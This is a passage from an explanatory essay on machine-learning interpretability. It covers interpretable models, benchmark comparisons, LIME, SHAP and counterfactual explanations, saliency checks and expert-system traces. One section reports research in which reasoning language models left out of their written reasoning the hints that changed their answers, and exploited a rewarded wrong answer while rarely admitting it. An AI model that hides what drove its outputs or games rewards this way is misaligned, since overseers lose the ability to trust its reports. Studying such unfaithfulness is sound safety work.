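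Another method in the project learned if-then rules from the data. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below that of the general population. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without that treatment.

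The neural networks had almost certainly also learned from the same records that asthma was protective. The researchers knew several ways to correct this, such as training again without the asthma patients. They decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead, even though it was less accurate. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

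Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on records from the project, covering 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They also used a much larger set of data to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs on patients outside the training data were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
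| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Nobody could read a random forest as a whole, or *boosted trees*, in which trees correct one another's errors. The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on returns to hospital. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

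The pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs. A total score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to 14% if everything else is average. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least another 1.0, which brings the risk to about 30% or more. A doctor can compare each of these numbers with what she knows about the disease.

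The asthma term was there too, and it lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more intensive care. They also found that the heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients in that range. Apparently someone had recorded every normal heart rate as 0.

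Caruana and colleagues say an expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average prediction about right. They describe this repair using old records and don't study doctors using a repaired model.

Seeing the term solves only part of the problem. Nobody can tell from the records how many asthmatics would die without intensive care, because hospitals gave it to nearly all of them. An expert who redraws the term has to estimate its value from other knowledge. Someone also has to notice that a term is wrong, which is easy with asthma but harder where experts know less. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) makes the general point that a model's readable terms still only describe correlations.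 A bank's curve might show that people with larger savings default less, but a customer who borrowed from her brother to increase her savings might be no safer.

The model that predicts returns to hospital is much less simple. It has almost 4,000 inputs and over 4,000 terms, so nobody could read it like a points card. Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by their effect on one patient, and usually fewer than 100 matter. For one high-risk patient, the top terms were 40 earlier hospital stays and 19 in the past year. Unlike a separate explanation layer, this list contains the numbers the model adds up, but an auditor checking the whole model would still have to read thousands of curves.

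### Many models that are almost equally good

Rudin gives a reason to expect readable models to do well, as one did on the pneumonia data. Many different models will fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

Suppose two models disagree on 100 of a bank's 1,000 test loans, and the more complex model is correct on 55 of those. It is one percentage point more accurate overall, but a fair coin lands heads at least 55 times in 100 tosses about 18% of the time. The bank therefore has little evidence that the complex model is better, and could choose the simpler, more readable one. Researchers call the set of nearly best models the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and the bank accepts up to 5% more errors, the set includes every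 model that gets at most 21% wrong.

Rudin offers this as a hypothesis. The main evidence is that very different methods often perform about equally well on the same data. The argument also has an awkward consequence, since the bank's choice of model would decide who gets a loan among the 100 applicants on whom the two models disagree.

The argument can fail when every model that performs nearly as well as the best one is complicated. When the inputs are the pixels of a photograph, the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about what the photograph shows. A sparrow can appear anywhere in the picture, so a short list of rules about pixels can't recognise it. Free text has the same problem, since "late" means something different in "often late" and "never late". Rudin accepts that the choice of method matters a great deal for images and speech.

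Rudin still thinks that image models could be more readable. Her group built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the typical throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. A person can see which throats the network compared, but the similarity scores come from layers that are as hard to read as any others.

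Even when data comes in columns, a scorecard that uses five facts will miss most of the relevant information if the outcome depends slightly on each of 300. More data can also weaken the argument for a simpler model. If the two models disagreed on 100,000 of a million test loans and one was right about 55,000 of them, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. A large lender may therefore have fewer equally accurate models to choose from than a small one.

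### How much accuracy a simple model gives up

In the 2000s, the statistician David Hand showed that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables.

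The newest rankings are less favourable. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give results for 99 versions of methods on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a standard set of tests, as of the end of October 2026. Some of them were:

| Method | Elo rating | How much lower the best error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
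| XGBoost, tuned (boosted trees) | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned (additive model) | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains both measures. As in chess, the difference between two methods' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A method with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. The last column compares a method's error on each dataset with the lowest error any method achieved on it.

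By these ratings, tuned XGBoost should beat the additive model on about 66% of datasets, but its error is only about 4% lower by the averages in the last column. Kumo-Tabular should win on about 99% of datasets, with an error about 18% lower. If the additive model had an AUC of 0.80 on some bank's loans, and we count error as 1 minus AUC, those differences would give an AUC of about 0.81 for XGBoost and 0.835 for Kumo-Tabular.

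The gap has been growing. In *TabArena* (2025), the best error was on average 15.0% lower than the tuned additive model's, and sixteen months later it was 21.2% lower. Most of the new leaders are *tabular foundation models*, large neural networks already trained on many tables, often artificial ones. A bank gives such a network its past loans and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. Each prediction depends on both the network's weights and all the past loans, so it is probably even harder to explain than one from the bank's own network.

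Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference was therefore a fairly good description of additive models and boosted trees, but it is less accurate for the best methods of 2026. An average over 51 datasets also doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose on its own loans by using a simpler model. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes in a 2018 competition that FICO ran with credit data, and that an additive model won a prize. Benchmarks also keep the data fixed, so they leave out the gains from reading a model and repairing the data, as in New York. But one percentage point of accuracy on 100,000 applications is 1,000 decisions, so a bank shouldn't dismiss a small difference without working out who would bear the extra errors.

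The result also depends on which simple model a bank tries. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree scored 0.932. On a third, XGBoost scored 0.638, the tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224, so neither simple model was a reasonable substitute.

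*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting quantities, additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually did best. For yes/no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, the ranking varied between datasets, and a dataset's characteristics were not a useful guide to which method would do best. A bank therefore has to try several methods, and those that search for the smallest model take much longer to train.

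### Rules for the clear cases

A simple model might be good enough for most cases even if it isn't for all of them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on the allocation of kidneys from dead donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which never reach a patient. The organisations that recover kidneys offer them to patients in order of priority, and a kidney deteriorates while patients and their doctors turn it down. Offering it out of sequence may save it, but this is unfair to the patients who are skipped.

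The researchers wanted to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, which has probability p. They set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence and 0.5 for needlessly taking an easy-to-place one out of sequence. The expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping a kidney in sequence and 0.5p for taking it out, so keeping it in has the lower expected penalty when p is above 2/3.

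The system estimated p with two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules that a program had selected from a random forest. Each branch or rule had a range for p, calculated from kidneys outside the training data. A model recommended an action only if the whole range was on one side of 2/3. For kidneys with a very poor quality score and two kinds of tissue damage, the tree's range was 0.03 to 0.07, so the tree recommended going out of sequence. For another group, the range was 0.49 to 0.71, so the tree made no recommendation. If neither model made a recommendation, or they contradicted each other, the system deferred the case.

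On 21,574 test kidneys, the results were:

| What the two readable models did | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recommended the same action | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree made a recommendation | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rule set made a recommendation | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

The readable models settled 93.5% of cases, and XGBoost decided the deferred ones in place of human experts. Overall accuracy, including XGBoost's decisions, was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone, and the average cost was 9.1% higher. How well human experts would have done on the deferred cases is unknown.

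Where the two readable models agreed, using them barely reduced accuracy. About two-thirds of the lost accuracy came from cases where only one of them made a recommendation. Many of these kidneys are close to the threshold, so some low accuracy is normal, but XGBoost did clearly better on them. If the system also deferred these cases, XGBoost would decide about 21% of kidneys and overall accuracy would rise to about 81.2%. A hospital system that wanted people to review the deferred cases would have to decide whether one more percentage point of accuracy was worth three times as many reviews.

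Readable rules also allowed an audit that XGBoost didn't. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the 113 rules behind the recommendations with medical literature. It suggested keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for interpretation, and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight called for allocating kidneys with signs of acute injury out of sequence, though recent studies suggest that such kidneys don't necessarily do worse after a transplant. As in the asthma example, the models had learned what doctors used to do. The researchers call the audit a proof of concept, and clinicians would still need to check the agent's suggestions.

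### Who gets a readable decision

The kidneys that the system deferred were not a random sample. Those of middling quality were much more likely to be among them. When the cases are people, the readable rules may likewise cover some groups better than others. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, studied systems that decide some cases by rules and send the rest to a black box. One of their examples predicts reoffending:

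1. If the person has no past crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five past crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three past crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use the random forest.

None of these rules covers anyone under 24, so a 22-year-old defendant always gets a prediction from the random forest, whatever his record, while many defendants over 30 get a prediction they can read and dispute.

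Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure the problem as the difference between the highest and lowest shares of a group that the rules cover. They trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods, using data on reoffending, income and employment, and compared groups by age, gender and race. In several cases the difference came close to 1, meaning the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. In the reoffending data, one method's rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other defendants. The differences tended to be largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of all cases. When the rules cover nearly all cases or almost none, there is less room for groups to differ.

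An institution can reduce this inequality. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the methods to reject any list whose coverage differed by more than 0.05 between groups in the training data. On new cases, the differences shrank considerably, while accuracy and the number of rules barely changed. The change didn't help with a related problem for individuals. Among almost equally accurate systems, some gave a person a readable rule and others sent the same person to the black box, so whether a defendant got reasons could depend on which system the court happened to choose.

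## Do explanations added to a complex model describe it truthfully?

If a court's readable rules don't cover a 22-year-old defendant, the court could add an explanation layer to its random forest to give him reasons. A bank could do the same with its neural network. But those reasons might not accurately describe how the model reached its result.

One way to check whether an explanation describes a model truthfully is to measure its *fidelity*. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines fidelity as how accurately a simpler model reproduces the black box's outputs. An explanation can therefore have perfect fidelity even if all of those outputs are wrong.

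### A simple formula for nearby cases

*LIME* explains one output by fitting a small formula to the model's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs each copy through the model. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it looks for a weighted sum g, using only a few inputs, that minimises

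Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z and π(z) is the weight for closeness. The weights inside g are the explanation.

An explanation can depend heavily on π, as the two-input network shows. In that network, moving home or changing job signals risk only if the other hasn't happened. An applicant who did both has four possible copies, including the unaltered one. Suppose each alteration multiplies a copy's weight by r. The best-fitting formula then gives moving home a weight of −(1 − r)/(1 + r), which is 0 if r is 1, −0.33 if r is 0.5, and −0.82 if r is 0.1. The weights differ only because a setting in the explanation program changed, since the network and the applicant are the same each time.

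As r approaches zero, the formula approaches 2 − a − b. This is exactly right for the applicant and for people who differ from her in one respect. But for someone who neither moved nor changed job, it gives 2 while the network outputs 0, so a formula can be accurate near one case and badly wrong a little further away.

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there might be no faithful formula if the model bends sharply even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result. They also tested LIME on models that used at most ten words to classify a book or DVD review, which were simple enough that the right answer was known. On average, LIME found over 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but people need it to explain complicated ones.

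### Shares of a score

*SHAP* divides the difference between one person's score and the average score among the inputs. It borrows the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give each input i the share

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

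M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output given only the person's values for the inputs in S. In other words, the program starts from the average output, adds the person's details one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. Since the order can matter, it averages these changes over all possible orders.

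In the two-input network, if all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average risk is 0.5. For an applicant who both moved and changed job, learning only that she moved leaves the average at 0.5, because she is equally likely to have changed job or not. Learning that she also changed job lowers it to 0. Moving home therefore contributes 0 if the program reveals it first and −0.5 if the program reveals it second, an average of −0.25. Changing job also contributes −0.25, and adding both contributions to the average risk gives her correct risk, 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

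An applicant who moved but kept his job has a risk of 1, and the same calculation gives him +0.25 for each input. So an officer who concluded from the first applicant's file that moving lowers risk would be wrong about the second. The officer could also be wrong about the first applicant. Her share of −0.25 for moving suggests that her risk would have been 0.25 if she hadn't moved, but the network would have given 1.

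Shapley values divide a model's output into shares, one for each input, using a function v that gives the output when only some inputs are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, only these shares satisfy three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every combination of other inputs. The proof does not specify what it means not to know an input, and people can define this in different ways.

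A network might use only whether an applicant moved and ignore whether she changed job. Suppose half of all applicants moved, half changed job, and 80% of those who changed job also moved. If the explanation program averages over people who resemble the applicant in the known facts, learning that she changed job raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.8, because she probably moved too. For an applicant who did both, the job change then gets a share of 0.15, although the network ignores it. If the program instead fills in unknown facts from the whole population, the job change gets 0, but the network may be given impossible combinations of facts, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two ways of averaging are sure to agree only when the inputs are independent.

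These problems are minor for a points card. SHAP is clearest for simple models like this, where it is least needed. If the inputs are independent, an input's share is its points multiplied by how far the person's value for that input is from the average.

### The nearest different answer

A program can find a counterfactual explanation without opening the model, by altering the inputs and running the model again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, say that the change should ideally be as small as possible. For the two-input network, the search takes a moment:

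| Applicant | Risk | SHAP share, moving home | SHAP share, changing job | Smallest changes that flip the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did neither | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Move home, or change job |
| Only moved home | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Not move, or change job too |
| Only changed job | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Keep the old job, or move too |
| Did both | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Not move, or keep the old job |

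The two refused applicants get identical SHAP shares, although one would have to change jobs and the other would have to move. The counterfactuals show this difference, and anyone with access to the model can easily check them by entering the altered facts and looking at the output.

Choosing among counterfactuals is difficult. An applicant can't undo a move, and changing jobs to get a loan seems like bad advice even though it would help with this network. Which change is "smallest" also depends on how one compares $1,000 of income with one late payment, and Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to the context. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change.

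### Rules copied from a network

An institution may want an explanation of the whole model rather than of a single case. A program called TREPAN runs many cases through the network and trains a decision tree on the network's answers, ignoring what happens inside. Another approach uses the network's weights. A ReLU unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so a program can work out which combinations of facts switch each unit on, then combine these conditions layer by layer into rules for the output.

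In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) used the weights in this way on small networks with six units in one hidden layer and three in the next. The rules agreed with the networks in every case. But a network that predicted from nine facts whether someone earned over $50,000 turned into 12,802 rules for the answer "yes". Keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training case left 553, which agreed with the network on 99.2% of test cases but were still too many for anyone to keep in mind.

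The shorter accounts did worse where people most need an explanation. The table gives fidelity on all test cases and on those the network got wrong:

| Data | Exact rules | Shortened rules | Shortened rules, all cases | Shortened rules, network's errors | TREPAN, all cases | TREPAN, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
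| Nursery places | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

The percentages for cars are consistent with a test that had only about 13 errors, so the exact figures mean little. Still, fidelity was lower on the network's errors in all four datasets, and researchers found a similar gap when they tested circuits in language models. A tree trained to copy a network's answers learns mostly from ordinary cases, while the network tends to make mistakes on unusual ones.

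If a bank explains its decisions using rules with 95% fidelity to its model, 500 of every 10,000 applicants would get reasons from rules that would have decided their case the other way. Even a tree that copies nearly all of a network's answers can do so without using the same facts. Similarly, Bench-Capon's networks were about 99% accurate in deciding claims for an invented benefit while mostly ignoring the claimant's age, even though eligibility depended on it.

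### Methods that disagree

A bank that tries several explanation methods on the same refusal may get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had run into this. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

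Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, they checked how similarly each pair of methods ranked the facts. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the rankings for several defendants were negatively correlated, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which had twenty facts. But LIME and SHAP ranked patches of photographs very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

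Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. In the bank's loan network, multiplying the refused applicant's inputs by the weights along their routes attributed +1.92 to her debts and +0.40 to her late payments, before the final conversion to a probability. Another method might set each input to zero in turn and record how far the total falls. It falls by 1.6 without her debts and by 1.2 without her late payments, because removing either one also switches on unit 2, which lowers the risk. Her debts matter nearly five times as much as her late payments in the first calculation, but only a third more in the second. If the bank instead compares her with someone whose debts take 55% of income, her debts account for only 0.16.

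Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which attribution is correct usually makes no sense until someone has specified the comparison. They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report such choices. Their conclusion seems right for the loan network, where each number is the answer to a different question. But the applicant has one question, whether to pay off debts or wait for her late payments to age, and a bank could pick a method that doesn't answer it.

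*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting for how much they agree. The bank would then have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, and the model might be smoother and easier to explain. But agreement alone isn't evidence that the explanations are true, since two methods can make the same mistake.

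### Explanations that change

Two runs of LIME on the same applicant can produce different lists of reasons, because LIME generates its altered copies at random. In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) attach a margin of error to each weight and choose new copies where they would reduce the uncertainty most. They report more repeatable explanations than four competing methods gave. With these margins, an officer could see whether debts really outrank late payments or came first by chance. The margins wouldn't cover the choice of r in the earlier example, because that choice isn't random.

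Small differences between people can also produce very different explanations. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model of heart disease. The researchers calculated SHAP shares for a patient and the 50 most similar patients. Age raised the predicted risk for some and lowered it for others, even among people of nearly the same age. For another patient, age's share rose steadily with age among similar people, which would lead most doctors to think that the model predicts higher risk for older patients. But when the researchers changed only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The shares of the other inputs had also changed with age, which a plot of age's share alone didn't show.

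Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, regards instability as unavoidable when a simple formula stands in for a complex model. He adds that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. This is a serious problem for an applicant, who might show that the stated reason is nonsense and learn only that the explanation was poor. It applies much less to counterfactuals, which one can test on the model itself.

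An unstable explanation can still be faithful, though. In the two-input network, the share for moving home correctly switches from +0.25 to −0.25 when a person also changes job, because the risk drops from 1 to 0. If a model treats similar people very differently, faithful explanations of its decisions will differ too, and the bank would have to defend the model itself.

### Scrambling the weights

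A simple test can catch explanations that have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the highlighting changed. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so highlighting that stays the same can't be describing what it learned.

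Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced the same pictures however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. Pictures from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After many layers had been scrambled, the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the picture.

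In another test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and the networks memorised the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge-detection program makes similar pictures without a network.

Whether an explanation method passes a test that scrambles the network depends partly on the images used. When an image contains a single object, a map of its edges looks like a good explanation of almost anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the answer, and Guided BackProp, which had failed the original test, passed. A method that fails the original test can therefore still be useful in some settings. A bank could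 test its own system the same way, by scrambling the network and seeing whether the refusal letters still give the same reasons.

All these failures can happen by accident, but a provider can also make a model's explanations look harmless on purpose.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer without a separate program. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, call this self-explanation. The model may write the explanation after its answer or write out its reasoning first. Reasoning written first can influence the answer, which makes it more promising as a record of how the model reached it, but the model may also use information that never appears in the text.

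When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers tracing its internal steps found that one set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that reason before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where picking a planted wrong answer earned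 a reward. The models learned to pick it on over 99% of questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned this strategy less than 2% of the time.

Planted hints may exaggerate the problem, because there can be little reason for a model's explanation to mention them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also from 2025, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used ordinary questions. They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two swapped. In 13% of question pairs, GPT-4o-mini consistently answered "yes" both times or "no" both times, with a plausible argument for each answer. The rate was only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

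The same Claude model did very badly on one test and very well on the other. The two results are compatible, because a model can avoid contradicting itself without reporting everything that influenced it. The hint experiment is more worrying for a benefits office, because if a claimant's surname or a caseworker's comment changed the decision, the written reasons might well leave it out. The models in these two experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may perform differently.

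### Finding faults

An explanation that is only partly right can still help a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the model and 12 suspected that snow mattered. After LIME had highlighted the parts of each picture that influenced the prediction, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

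Another of their models sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. On ordinary websites about the same subjects, a model of this kind was right only 57% of the time. Removing many of the misleading words raised that to 69% but lowered accuracy on the original posts.

Neither use requires a complete explanation. A developer who sees snow highlighted can collect pictures of huskies in snow and test whether the model relies on the snow. If the explanation was wrong, the developer loses an afternoon, whereas an applicant who gets a wrong reason may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want researchers to stop using explanations of black boxes to win users' trust, accept that the tools help with debugging.

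The researchers had planted one obvious fault in the wolf model. LIME is less useful for showing that a model has no faults, because a few highlighted patches or words can't reveal everything else the model might respond to.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues accept that people will draw conclusions from explanations regardless of disclaimers, so they want providers to state which conclusions are safe. In their example, a bank turns down a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that $15,000 would also be enough and that the offer will still hold when she is 34. She might also assume that similar people would get the same advice, but a counterfactual explanation can be correct without guaranteeing any of these things.

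The proposed *explanation card* adds the missing information. One example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. The bank advises the applicant to open a savings account with 100 DM. The card states that this advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that housing and other loans make no difference. It warns that a new job or another dependant might change the result. It also describes the similar applicants who would get the same advice.

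Their card for SHAP, meant for doctors, plots the shares of similar patients. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk that the researchers found when they varied only age. A doctor can read the plot as showing roughly how age affects the prediction only if the lines are close together. They are far apart for the patient whose predicted risk fell with age, so the doctor knows not to read that patient's plot this way.

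How much extra work the provider has to do to make such a card depends on the model. The safe range for a counterfactual is easy to read from a decision tree, but it may be very hard to prove for a large network. The dotted lines on the SHAP card come from the cases the researchers tried, so an untested patient could fall outside them. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether people understand the cards, and they admit that the SHAP version is rather technical.

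A card can still show a condition that a bare counterfactual would hide. An applicant who reads that she must not open a checking account will probably wonder why, and the bank might too. The card describes the tree correctly but doesn't explain why that condition is there.

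## How can a long rule chain be made easier to explain?

Unlike the explanations a bank might add to a neural network, a trace of a rule chain records the steps the system took, so nobody has to estimate how faithful it is. But it leaves out the reasons behind the rules, and it may be far too long to read. Some fixes add those reasons, and others shorten or reword the trace.

### Recording the reasons

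Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, explains that expert systems can't justify their advice because their designers leave out the reasoning behind the rules, which the program doesn't need in order to run. Swartout compares this to following a recipe, since someone can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows try the program while he answered their questions himself. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which a trace could show. Others wanted to know why its advice was sensible, such as why it recommended a lower dose for a while. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. People also misunderstood the program's questions. One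 person couldn't tell whether kidney function that was abnormal but steady counted as "stable".

The easiest way to supply reasons is to store a sentence of explanation with each rule. But the program can then print only the answers that somebody thought of in advance, and if someone changes a rule without updating its sentence, the explanation will be wrong. Swartout instead had a second program write the program that gives the advice. He gave the second program medical facts, such as that both digitalis and low potassium make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. Separately, he gave it general methods, such as reducing the dose when a patient has a condition that adds to a drug's dangerous effects. The second program combined these into specific instructions, such as reducing the dose when potassium is low, and recorded how it did so. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, used that record to answer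 questions about why an instruction made sense.

Keeping facts and methods apart also made the system easier to change. Most of the methods for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given new facts. But somebody has to write down all the facts and methods before the adviser exists, which is hard if experts can't say why they follow a rule, as Clancey found with MYCIN. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major parts of the digitalis adviser this way, but XPLAIN didn't help users who misunderstood a question. An institution also has to keep the record, because an explanation program can't recover lost data, such as the data behind Arkansas's home-care hours.

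### Recording the plan

NEOMYCIN, the rebuilt version of MYCIN, included the strategy behind its questions in its explanations. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) compares how the two programs answered WHY. When MYCIN asked whether a patient, Mary, lived in crowded conditions, it explained the question by printing a rule that treated crowding as weak evidence for one kind of bacterium. When NEOMYCIN asked whether Mary had been in hospital recently, it explained that it was filling in her general medical history and still had some general questions left.

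NEOMYCIN could do this because its builders wrote the strategy as separate rules that mentioned no particular disease. One such rule might be to ask a general question before a specific one. The program could state the rule by itself or explain how it applied to the case, for example that it was asking about medicines in general to find out about penicillin.

Such answers suit students who are learning how to make a diagnosis. They are less useful to someone who wants to dispute a decision, because they explain why a question comes at this point but not why a hospital stay matters medically. NEOMYCIN's answer about Mary would also have fitted many other questions.

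### What the listener already knows

A chain with all its reasons attached may still have the wrong number of steps for a particular user. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe had users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10, and scored each concept in the chain for complexity and importance. Their program mentioned a concept if its complexity was between the user's rating and two points above it. It also mentioned any concept whose importance was at least two points above the rating, and it always included the start and end of the chain. When a user asked for more detail, the program raised the upper limit on complexity by two points.

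Their example explains how overactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium, cause kidney stones:

| Step, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Rating 3 | Rating 3, more detail | Rating 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| More cyclic AMP (a chemical signal) | 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
| More active bone-dissolving cells | 8 | 1 | – | – | yes |
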